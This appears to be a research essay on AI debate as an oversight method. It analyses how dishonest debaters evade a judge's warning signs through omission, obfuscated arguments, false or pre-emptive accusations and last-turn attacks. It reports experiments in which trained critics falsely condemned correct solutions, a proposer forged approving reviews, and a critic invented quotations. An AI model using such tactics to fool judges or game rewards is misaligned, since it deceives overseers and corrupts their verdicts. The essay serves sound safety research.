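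The notes from those sessions include advice for dishonest consultants. When a judge asks for evidence for the other answer, the consultant can lie and claim the story contains none. But a judge may find that suspicious, since someone must have had a reason for offering the other answer. In that case, according to the notes, it can be useful to "act compliant with what the judge wants". Refusing to help had in effect become a warning sign, and the consultants cooperated instead. The judges seem to have noticed, because the notes also include a warning to judges not to believe a debater just for engaging with them.

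This line of informal advice is the closest thing to direct evidence from this kind of experiment that people change their tactics to suit a suspicious judge. However, the researchers did not count how often consultants tried the tactic or how often it worked. The advice also concerns consultancy, where no opponent could point out what the helpful consultant had left out.

A debater looking for a substitute needs a tactic that persuades the judge but isn't on the list of signs, and there are many to choose from. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 37 tactics of honest and deceptive speech for a study of Avalon, a game in which some players hide which side they are on. A course on jargon and padding would cover what it calls technobabble and vague filler, but probably not weaponised candour, false consensus or strategic uncertainty. The catalogue shows only how many options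 there are. Some may persuade less well than the tactic they replace, in which case the course has still helped the judge somewhat.

### Deceiving with true statements

A debater can also deceive through the choice of facts instead of the style of the argument. In the lease example, clause 12 permits subletting but clause 31 forbids it. The dishonest debater can use only true, plain statements by quoting clause 12 and leaving out clause 31.

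Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, treat skewed presentation without false information as one of three main types of manipulation. They prompted a small language model to give ordinary and manipulative answers to the same questions, and asked larger models to score each answer for manipulation. The judges did fairly well, with GPT-4.1 giving the manipulative answer the higher score in about 89% of comparisons, averaged over nine kinds of manipulation. But nobody had trained the small model to get manipulative answers past these judges. The researchers also left out four kinds of manipulation, in some cases because the ordinary answers already contained them. For example, ordinary answers often presented two options as if there were no others, so a judge who learned to distrust false dilemmas would have marked down many of them too.

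To deceive by omission, a debater needs to know what the judge cannot check and what the opponent will fail to mention, but little about the judge's training. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study omission in a mathematical model where rhetoric plays no part. Each speech reveals one true fact, and the judge draws the right conclusion from the facts revealed so far. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, the honest debater can reveal them all, and the debate leads to the truth. If it depends on more, the verdict can be badly wrong.

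Suppose a lease has five possible amendments. Each one, if signed, reverses the tenant's right to sublet, and the judge thinks each has a 50% chance of being signed. With three turns, the honest debater can reveal whether three of them are signed. The opponent uses its turns on true but irrelevant clauses. Even a perfectly rational judge with no weakness for jargon would be left at even odds, because either of the two hidden amendments could still reverse the answer.

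Omitting evidence is riskier when an opponent can supply it. In consultancy there is no opponent, and Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the wrong verdicts there to judges who could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, where the honest side can supply what the other leaves out, judges were right ten percentage points more often than in consultancy. Even so, in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition. Rhetoric and style contributed to only 8%. These shares are rough because there were only about 25 wrong verdicts in total, and one verdict could have several causes. Still, they suggest that a dishonest debater who gave up every rhetorical trick would have kept most of its chances of winning.

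Leaving something out can affect the rest of an account. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe an experiment in which truth tellers and liars carried out the same mission, but the liars had to omit one part when they described it. The liars gave less detail than the truth tellers even about the parts they described truthfully. They said they had tried to keep their stories simple, and the more they did this, the less detail they gave. This is a habit of human liars, and a debater trained on verdicts would presumably drop it if it led to lost debates.

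### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, though neither can say where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*) encountered such arguments when they ran debates between people on physics questions.

A simplified example shows how a dishonest debater can hide an error. RSA-2048 is a very large number. A reliable test easily shows that it is not prime, but factoring it is extremely hard. The honest debater uses the test to argue that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*, and it has none above *X*. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater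 can say the same about the proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this case would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. But for the physics questions they studied, they could always build obfuscated arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would support the wrong answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say, but has about an even chance of being false. The debater argues from it as if it were true, then defends it with further claims of the same kind. After many repetitions, the argument rests on several false claims that nobody has identified.

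If one step of a hundred-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The honest debater can object that any given step may be wrong, but a dishonest debater can raise the same objection to a sound argument. Even if the judge is 99% sure of each of a hundred independent steps, the chance that all of them are correct is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

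A dishonest debater needs to know only that the judge cannot check everything. The argument needs no jargon, fallacies or emotional language. It must be long, so a judge who had learned to distrust length might penalise it. But honest arguments on hard questions are long too. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that each had around 30 sub-questions when less than half of the argument was written out. A judge could therefore learn little about an argument's honesty from its length on the questions where obfuscation is possible.

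How often the tactic would be useful is less certain. Barnes and Christiano say it is less obviously helpful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier options, such as being ambiguous, steering attention away from weak points or deliberately misreading the opponent. Michael and colleagues did not find that obfuscated arguments were a significant problem. Their debaters could quote from a short story, and the debates revealed only 3.5% of the text on average. When a few quotations can settle a question, a debater has little room to make an argument too long to check.

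### Signs that are hard to remove

A warning sign would be hard to avoid if no one could defend a false position without showing it. Research on liars offers some candidates. According to *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* (Maier, Niehaus and colleagues, 2018), a liar's account may lack a feature of true accounts because the liar thinks it sounds suspicious or can't invent it. The researchers asked 135 people to imagine lying to a boss about being late. Participants said they would include most of the ordinary details of a memory but avoid most of the features that depart from a typical story or make the speaker look unsure.

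Liars stop avoiding a feature as suspicious once someone tells them that it helps, as the blackboard lesson did. Features that they find hard to invent should stay useful for longer. Maier and colleagues cite a study by Hommers in which children's invented accounts scored higher overall than their true ones, but three criteria still distinguished the two: unexpected complications, references to related events outside the story, and accurate descriptions of things the child did not understand. The last is particularly hard to fake, because the liar has to know the detail and also how it would look to someone who didn't understand it. Across many studies of adults, even the criteria that liars supposedly find hard to invent separate truths from lies only weakly, by 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.13 for the ones they supposedly avoid as suspicious.

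The blackboard experiment also scored accounts on a second list, Reality Monitoring, which the liars had not learned. Details of sight, sound, place and time raise an account's score on this list, and thoughts and reasoning lower it. Heavily coached liars still scored lower than truth tellers, 2.95 against 3.60 out of 5, but the gap was half what it had been with light coaching (2.65 against 3.95). More than half of the narrowing came from a fall in the truth tellers' scores, perhaps because the lesson had encouraged them to talk about thoughts and feelings. Coaching in one list therefore also made the other less able to separate liars from truth tellers, and the remaining gap may have survived only because nobody had coached the liars on the second list.

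In a debate, the most promising warning sign is a shortage of good evidence. Judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues learned to suspect AI systems that quoted little or whose quotations did not fit their argument. The judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. However, the AI was GPT-4, a 2023 model, and according to the notes, the sign appeared because GPT-4 was "bad at spin". When skilled people defended the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. Wrong answers often have some true evidence in their favour, which a good debater will find.

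A debater cannot quote evidence that does not exist. The dishonest debater in the lease example can leave out clause 31, but once the honest side has quoted it, the dishonest debater has to explain it away. It might claim that the clause applies only to leases signed after 2019, but the judge can read the clause and see no such limit. The verifiability approach to lie detection works on a related principle. A debater defending a false position may therefore have to make claims that fail when checked, provided that the honest debater raises the right point and the judge can carry out the check. Checking mostly fails against an obfuscated argument, because almost any step the judge chooses to check will be correct.

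## How a dishonest debater turns the signs against an honest opponent

A dishonest debater avoids suspicion by not showing the signs judges are taught to look for. It can gain more by accusing its honest opponent of showing them, because judges may have instructions to act on such accusations. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other player reveals, even if the debate then fails to settle the original question. The threat of exposure should deter manipulation, and they rely on it even when a debater tries to talk the judge into doing something dangerous, since the opponent can win by pointing out the attempt.

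This works only if judges can tell whether a debater has exposed a real trick or merely alleged one. A judge who believes a false accusation will punish the honest side, and the dishonest debater can then win the dispute about the lease without addressing clause 31.

Irving and colleagues also want a single exposed flaw to be enough to win, because a short debate cannot cover every point. A dishonest debater therefore needs only one of its accusations to succeed. If a judge has a 10% chance of believing each false accusation, independently of the rest, the chance of believing at least one out of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The rule can also help the honest debater. If the judge counts a false accusation as a flaw in the accuser's case, the honest debater could win by showing that just one of the ten was false.

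Irving and colleagues point out that when only winning counts, a debater who is behind benefits from taking gambles. Once the honest side has quoted clause 31, the dishonest debater might have a 10% chance of winning. An accusation that the judge believes 30% of the time would triple that chance, even if failure meant certain defeat.

### Why training gives accusations more force

A course in warning signs teaches judges names for faults, and a dishonest debater can use those names to accuse an honest opponent. An untrained judge may dismiss the complaint that a speech is "manipulative", but a trained judge who hears the word "jargon" knows what to look for and may find it in an honest speech. Honest debaters may also show other warning signs, such as speaking at length, stressing one clause heavily because it decides the case, or sounding confident because they have read it.

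An accusation also affects whose speech the judge searches for warning signs, so even accurate accusations can mislead a judge when only one side makes them. In the invented example, 60% of dishonest speeches and 20% of honest ones contained the sign before the dishonest debater learned to avoid it. A judge who noticed the sign only 30% of the time it appeared was right in 56% of debates. Suppose the dishonest debater now points out the sign whenever the honest side shows it, and never invents one. The judge then sees the sign in all the honest speeches that contain it (20%), but still in only 18% of dishonest speeches, and is right 49% of the time. If both debaters pointed out each other's signs, the judge would be right 70% of the time.

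People may also condemn more readily when they can rely on something other than their own judgement. In an experiment in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, people who chose to ask for an algorithm's verdict on a statement made an accusation almost 85% of the time when the algorithm flagged a lie. One explanation in the paper is that the algorithm let them pass on responsibility for the accusation. The people who asked may also have been suspicious already. A list of warning signs might let a judge pass on responsibility in the same way.

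### Three ways to accuse an honest debater

A false accusation is easiest to defend when it cites a real warning sign that has an innocent cause. In the lease example, the honest debater quotes clause 31, under which the tenant shall not "assign, underlet or part with possession". The dishonest debater replies that its opponent is hiding behind legal jargon. The judge checks the speech and finds jargon, which makes the charge seem more credible. The honest debater then has to admit that the words are there, explain that they come from the lease and say what they mean.

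That reply might take 200 characters, while the accusation takes about 40. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe early debates between people, held in 2019, in which each statement could have at most 350 characters. Under that limit, the reply would use more than half of a turn that the honest debater needs for its own case.

A dishonest debater can also invent a warning sign. If it falsely says that the honest side misquoted clause 31, the judge can open the lease and see that the quotation is accurate. Saying that the clause was quoted "out of context" is safer, because the honest side may have to show that nothing else in a forty-page lease changes the clause's meaning. Charges of being "evasive" or "overconfident" are even harder to refute, because they are matters of degree. These invented signs resemble the spurious flaws that AI models trained as critics sometimes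 report.

Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters use a milder version of this tactic. In a debate about whether the water level changes when a floating iceberg melts, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and then asked a different one. Calling a question unclear suggests that the questioner is at fault, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell whether the complaint is fair.

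A dishonest debater can discredit a true accusation before the opponent makes it. Before anyone mentions clause 31, the dishonest debater might tell the judge, "My opponent can't answer clause 12, so expect to hear that I'm hiding something." When the honest debater truthfully says that the other side has left out clause 31, the judge has already heard that this is a trick. To rebut the charge, the honest debater has to make the accusation that the judge now distrusts.

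This tactic is risky for the accuser because it alerts the judge that there may be something to hide. The honest debater can also get around it by reading out clause 31 without complaining that anyone left it out. Pre-emption therefore works best when the honest debater can only complain, for instance that an argument is too long to check.

Outside debates, people often turn an accusation back on the accuser. Psychologists call one form of this DARVO, short for "deny, attack, and reverse victim and offender", in which people accused of misconduct deny it, attack the accuser and then present the accuser as the real offender (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026). *The Influence of Deny, Attack, Reverse Victim and Offender* reports that about 72% of people who had confronted someone over a harm said they had met with all three responses. Those who met with more of them also blamed themselves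 more. These figures come from the confronters' own accounts, so they cannot show how often the accused person was guilty, but they suggest that people readily make counter-accusations without any training.

### The advantage of speaking last

A false accusation is most useful in the final speech, when the opponent can no longer reply. The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much moving last can help. In the six-pixel version, when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 87.4% of games moving first and 90.4% moving second. When the liar could change its claim during the game, those rates fell to 67.4% and 81.5%. Revealing pixels is very different from making accusations, but the results suggest that speaking order matters more when a debater can adapt its claims during the debate.

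Irving and colleagues propose asking judges for their opinion after each statement. They write that the debate is not working if the judge still changes sides with every new statement at the end. A successful last-minute accusation would show up as such a swing. They also suggest letting both debaters speak at the same time, which removes the advantage of going second. But neither debater could answer an accusation made in the last round, so both could make one safely.

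An early accusation can also help the dishonest debater by putting the honest one on the defensive. Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest side presented a compelling case and the honest side could only attack it. The dishonest debater had often broken the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were true within that framework. An honest debater who spends its turns explaining why it used jargon has fewer left to present a better framework.

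### What accusations do to the judge's accuracy

By the end of the avoidance stage in the running example, the taught sign appeared in 5% of the dishonest debater's speeches and 20% of the honest debater's. The judge was right 42.5% of the time.

Now the dishonest debater accuses the honest one in every debate. When the honest speech doesn't contain the sign, the judge still believes the accusation 30% of the time. The judge therefore counts 44% of honest speeches as manipulative (the 20% that contain the sign, plus 30% of the other 80%), and accuracy falls to 30.5%.

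The honest debater can make accusations too, and they will be true. For example, a debater that leaves out clause 31 is misleading the judge, even if it uses plain language. The result depends on how often the judge believes each side.

| Accusations | Dishonest speeches counted as manipulative | Honest speeches counted as manipulative | Judge is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
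| Dishonest side only, believed 30% of the time | 5% | 44% | 30.5% |
| Both sides, each believed 30% of the time | 33.5% | 44% | about 45% |
| Both sides, true ones believed 60% of the time and false ones 10% | 62% | 28% | 67% |

If *t* is the share of true accusations that the judge believes and *f* the share of false ones, accuracy when both sides accuse is

0.425 + 0.475*t* − 0.4*f*.

Whether accusations help depends on the gap between *t*, the share of true accusations the judge believes, and *f*, the share of false ones. For example, a judge who believes 30% of false accusations must also believe at least 41% of true ones for accuracy to reach 50%. A course that makes judges more willing to believe any accusation raises both numbers and may do little good, so it has to make them better at telling true accusations from false ones. Researchers studying inoculation games were divided over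 the same distinction between discrimination and response bias.

If both debaters always accuse each other, the judge learns nothing from whether a debater has made an accusation. Accusations are equally common among honest and dishonest debaters, so their diagnostic value is 1. Suppose instead that honest debaters made accusations only when they had found something, in 60% of debates, while dishonest debaters did so in every debate. Silence would then prove that a debater was honest, and an accusation would have a diagnostic value of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, as a sign of dishonesty. But a dishonest debater could remove this difference by making accusations in only 60% of debates. An accusation takes only one sentence, so dishonest debaters can easily match how often honest ones make them. The judge therefore has to rely on the content of the accusation, usually by checking it.

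### Do people believe false accusers?

Rucker and Pratkanis (2001), in *Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic*, measured how blame shifts when people accuse others of their own misdeeds. In their first experiment, 58 students watched a staged video of a game in which three players promised aloud to cooperate and then voted in secret. The scores showed that one player was breaking the promise, but not which one. Half of the students saw a version in which the man in the middle angrily asked which of the others had lied.

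In the second experiment, 43 students watched the same video after reading questionnaires that the players had supposedly filled in. Some students read answers that made the future accuser look keen to win. In the fourth experiment, 83 students read about pupils who had received copies of a stolen chemistry test. One of them, Jack, took a copy home and scored 93. In some versions, Jack told the teacher about the stolen test and said he suspected classmates of using it.

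The table gives average blame on nine-point scales, first when the accuser kept quiet and then when he made the accusation. Higher numbers mean more blame.

| Situation | Accuser | Other suspects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game, no background information | 5.34 → 3.97 | 3.73 → 4.74 and 5.18 → 5.56 |
| Game, accuser seems cooperative | 5.53 → 3.50 | 3.37 → 3.80 and 4.05 → 5.88 |
| Game, accuser seems keen to win | 7.00 → 5.63 | 3.70 → 4.13 and 4.30 → 4.98 |
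| Stolen test, accusation before the teacher is suspicious | 7.67 → 6.50 | 4.89 → 5.90 |
| Stolen test, accusation after the teacher is suspicious | 7.67 → 6.32 | 4.89 → 5.19 |

In every situation, accusing others reduced the blame on the accuser and increased the blame on someone else. Rucker and Pratkanis stress that suspicion of the accuser did not significantly weaken the effect. The accusation reduced blame on the accuser by 2.03 points when he seemed cooperative and by 1.37 when he seemed keen to win. But the experiment that tested this had only 43 students, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

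The ranking matters more for a debate, because the judge has to choose one side. In these experiments, an accusation reversed the ranking only when people had little other evidence. The accuser went from the most blamed player to the least blamed when viewers had no particular reason to suspect him, but he remained the most blamed when they did. Jack likewise remained more suspect than the average of the others who had taken a copy.

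Believing the accuser could also be reasonable. Viewers of the game had no proof that he was the liar, and an innocent player might have complained in the same way. Jack's report was partly true, since another pupil had handed out the test, and someone who had cheated might be less likely to mention that. The experiments show that accusations are persuasive, but they do not give a clean estimate of *f*.

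The third experiment is closer to a charge made in advance. Sixty students read about a border war between two invented countries. In some versions, one country had earlier accused the other of planning an attack. The accusation moved blame towards the accused country by 0.73 points on a nine-point scale. News rumours that the accuser had started the war moved blame the other way by 0.93 points. The accusation worked about as well with the rumours as without them, though rumours are weak evidence compared with a clause that a judge can read. The accusation had no effect on how moral or respectable either country seemed.

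Judges may fail to guard against this tactic because they expect it to backfire. After rating Jack, the students read about another pupil who planned to avoid suspicion by accusing someone else, and 76.8% of them thought the teacher would become more suspicious of him. Yet most had just read about Jack making an accusation, which had lowered that group's suspicion of Jack.

### Why accusers gain trust

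People may trust accusers more because they take an accusation as a sign of principle. Kennedy and Schweitzer (2018), in *Building trust by tearing others down*, asked 592 online participants to read a business discussion about a glue that might cause cancer in children. One presenter suggested selling it in countries with weaker rules. Readers' trust in the other presenter averaged 5.65 out of 7 when that presenter called this unethical, 5.35 when they made a general moral statement that accused nobody, and 5.26 when they said nothing. In a second experiment, students saw one actor cheat and another accuse him of it, and the accusation again increased trust in the accuser.

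These accusations had a real basis, so the results also suggest that an honest debater can gain from making a true accusation. Kennedy and Schweitzer found that the gain in trust depended on whether the accusation turned out to be true and whether the accuser had behaved similarly. This suggests that exposing a false accuser could undo the gain.

The costly-signal explanation, in which an accusation is credible because the accuser risks retaliation or a damaged reputation, fits a workplace better than a debate. A debater who will never meet the judge again risks neither, unless the rules penalise false accusations. The judge should therefore give little credit for the mere willingness to accuse, but human judges may give more out of habit from ordinary life.

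### Dismissing a true accusation

Dishonest debaters also need to lower *t* by stopping judges from believing true accusations. The best evidence comes from politics, where the "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gains by dismissing a true story as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician making an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some then saw no response, while others saw a statement attributed to the politician that dismissed the report as misinformation. One version of the statement said it was hard to know what to believe nowadays, and another blamed political opponents.

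When people read a written report of the remark, the two versions of the dismissal raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.17 standard deviations even among supporters of the other party. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read a report with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either dismissal. In the fifth experiment, where participants were asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, the dismissals lowered belief in the story from 44% to about 35%. Earlier experiments with less precise questions had found no significant change in belief, so some people may have supported the politician more without doubting the story.

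Calling the report fake may not have added much to an ordinary denial. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues found a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations between the two, which was not statistically significant. A debater might therefore protect itself almost as well by denying a true accusation as by accusing the accuser.

When participants had watched the remark on video, only one of the four tests found a significant benefit for the politicians. People seem harder to talk out of something they have seen for themselves, which suggests that an honest debater should show the judge the missing clause instead of describing what the opponent did. But the wording of the politicians' statements may explain part of the difference between video and text, because those about video alleged that it was a deepfake, a more demanding claim than saying that a written report was untrue.

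### When can the honest debater answer?

None of these experiments is much like a refereed debate. The accused players and pupils never replied, and participants usually saw one accusation in a short story. A debate judge hears both sides and knows that each has a reason to attack the other. In UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001), Pratkanis suggests asking what an accuser has to gain and what evidence supports the accusation. The first question doesn't help in a zero-sum debate, since both debaters gain the same thing, but the second is more useful.

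Other differences favour the dishonest side. Barnes and colleagues told their judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful, so discrediting one debater made the other more credible. The accusers in the experiments used a fixed script written by researchers, whereas an adaptive debater can learn which accusations its judge believes.

The honest debater's obvious defence is to answer the charge and expose it, since ignoring it may look bad. *Anger Damns the Innocent* found that people judged suspects who stayed silent to be at least as guilty as those who replied angrily. Nearly 5,000 online participants and 136 professionals, including fraud investigators and auditors, took anger as a sign of guilt, although people were angrier when falsely accused. Calm replies looked the most innocent, according to an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school.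 An AI debater can presumably learn to stay calm, so the problem is more serious for human debaters.

A bare denial can also do harm. *There was not, they did not* describes research by Wegner in which people read newspaper headlines about named individuals. A headline denying that someone had links to the Mafia left a worse impression of that person than a neutral one, and sometimes did as much damage as a direct accusation. The honest debater in the lease example would therefore do better not to say "I am not misleading you". It could reply that the difficult words come from the lease, point to the page and explain that "underlet" means "sublet", all of which the judge can check.

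The dishonest debater can also reply, so a right of reply does not necessarily make the judge more accurate. Suppose that without replies the judge believes 60% of true accusations and 30% of false ones, and is right 59% of the time. If replies reduce belief in both kinds of accusation by 20 percentage points, the judge is right 57.5% of the time. Replies help only if they discredit false accusations sufficiently more than true ones. There is some reason to expect this when the judge can consult independent evidence. In a further experiment on the liar's dividend, the same researchers found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

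The judge is the only fact-checker in a debate, so an honest debater's chance of answering an accusation depends on how easily the judge can check it. If the dishonest debater says that clause 31 was misquoted, the honest debater needs one more turn and a judge willing to check the text. An accusation of using jargon is harder to answer because the jargon is real, but the judge can still see where it came from and whether the plain version means the same thing. If the dishonest debater calls an honest physics argument long and evasive, the judge may have no way to check whether the length was necessary, and would then have to take the honest debater's explanation on trust.

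## What debaters trained against a frozen judge have learned to do

In the psychology experiments, researchers wrote the false accusations. In several experiments from 2026, AI debaters had to discover what a judge would believe, and some learned to accuse correct opponents of mistakes they had not made. The judges were frozen AI models, and nobody had taught them a list of warning signs. These experiments are therefore direct evidence that training can produce false accusations, but only indirect evidence about whether debaters learn to avoid warning signs.

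Most of them use an uneven form of debate. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The proposer can give any answer. The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, so it is the honest debater only when the solution is wrong.

### A critic that attacked every solution

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, to play both proposer and critic in debates about the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. In the short debate, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the long debate, the proposer then answered the criticism and the critic replied again. For comparison, the researchers also trained the proposer without a critic, once on the judge's verdicts alone (consultancy)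 and once on the true answers.

Debate seemed to work when measured only by the solutions. The proposer got more problems right as training went on, and with the Llama judge both versions of debate scored between consultancy and training on the true answers.

But the judge's verdicts got worse. In the long version, they deteriorated sharply after about 50 training steps, or roughly 25,000 debates, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It repeated that the solution was incomplete and fell short of a proof, whether or not it had found a mistake.

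In the long version, the critic also learned to delay its attack, a tactic nobody had scripted. It agreed in its first reply that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

A stronger judge slowed the decline but did not stop it. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, its verdicts were almost perfect at first, but it too rejected more correct solutions as training continued. The researchers attribute this to the rules of the game, which always reward the critic for a rejection, give it no reason to be honest, and let it speak last.

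The comparison with consultancy is weak evidence that debate produces better solutions, because it rests on one training run for each method and the researchers had spent more effort on the prompts for debate. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is stronger, since it appeared with both judges.

### How solutions can improve while verdicts get worse

A proposer can learn mathematics from a judge that keeps rejecting correct answers, because training compared each solution with the proposer's other attempts at the same problem. The proposer improves as long as correct attempts receive more reward than wrong ones, even if the judge rejects most of both.

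Suppose a share *a* of the attempts at a problem are correct, and the judge accepts a share *c* of the correct attempts and a share *w* of the wrong ones. The average reward is *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*, so a correct attempt beats the average by

(1 − *a*)(*c* − *w*).

The table uses invented numbers, with 80% of attempts correct.

| Stage of training | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Verdicts that are right | Correct attempt's lead over the average |
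| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 90% | 40% | 84% | 0.10 |
| Late | 20% | 5% | 35% | 0.03 |

Late in training, the judge is wrong about two times in three, but correct attempts still earn more reward than wrong ones. The proposer therefore keeps improving, though the signal is weaker. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, likewise argues that a proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's does not, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

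How much the critic's false accusations matter therefore depends on what people use after training. Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. They accept that the critic may lie, comparing it to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The false accusations would do much more harm to anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts.

If the judge believes accusations against correct answers more readily than accusations against wrong ones, *c* − *w* becomes negative and training rewards mistakes, so the solutions get worse too. Teaching the judge warning signs could have this effect. In the running example, once the dishonest debater had learned to avoid the taught sign, the sign appeared in 20% of honest speeches and 5% of dishonest ones. A judge who rejected every solution with the sign would accept 80% of the correct solutions and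 95% of the wrong ones, and the proposer would learn to produce wrong solutions. This did not happen in the mathematics experiment, where the critic's abuse apparently did not depend much on what the solution looked like.

### A critic that kept the proposer in check

Kenton and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with stronger models and harder problems. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Both debaters used the same model, which was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. It gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

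| What the proposer trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts after a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

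The difference after the peak matters more, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, the proposer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak.

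The proposer without a critic learned to write approving comments inside its solutions and falsely attribute them to the judge or to an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, having assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive later in the afternoon. The proposer then had its imaginary critic confirm each step and its imaginary judge call the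 logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

The judge's instructions already included "Ignore persuasive language", but this general warning did not stop the proposer from forging reviews. Adding a critic did stop the forged reviews, though the proposer still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### What the critic learned

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. One told it to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. The other told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and its behaviour was the same under both sets of instructions. Training rewarded the critic for rejections, and that reward outweighed an explicit instruction to be truthful.

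The trained critic relied mainly on two tactics. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won one or two of eight votes but seldom a majority.

A judge with time to reason could see through some bluffs. In one debate, the proposer had to find when three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence, and correctly gave *x* = 64 and *x* = 1/4. The critic claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error" in how the proposer had handled a first term of zero. The judge worked through the algebra, found that the proposer had checked that case properly, and upheld the solution.

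These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They then imposed limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and the game became stable.

A word limit prevents a critic from exploiting length without relying on the judge to notice the tactic. Under the limit, the critic still used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for what it called catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. It may have already been using this emphasis rather than adopting it to replace length, since it was more aggressive when it had more words. The limit may also prevent an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake, which can take more than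 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues offer an explanation for why their judge held up better than the one in the Qwen experiment. The Qwen proposer could already solve most of its easier problems, and they suspect this led the Qwen researchers to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. The length of the critics' arguments may also matter, since the Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Speaking last cannot explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment. The two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

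Kenton and colleagues checked whether their debaters were still improving by pitting each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and vice versa. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the proposer at about 40%, with no clear sign that the two kept adapting to each other without getting better overall. This is some evidence that training had settled, which matters for the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. But the opponents all came from the same training run, so the check could not reveal a winning tactic that neither side had tried.

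### Invented quotations and angry rebuttals

The critic became far more dishonest when the judge could not check its claims. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations and attributed them to the proposer, or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Nearly all of its valid criticisms pointed out copying mistakes.

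The judge had access to the solution and still accepted the false quotations, so letting a judge check quotations does little good if it lacks the time or ability to do so.

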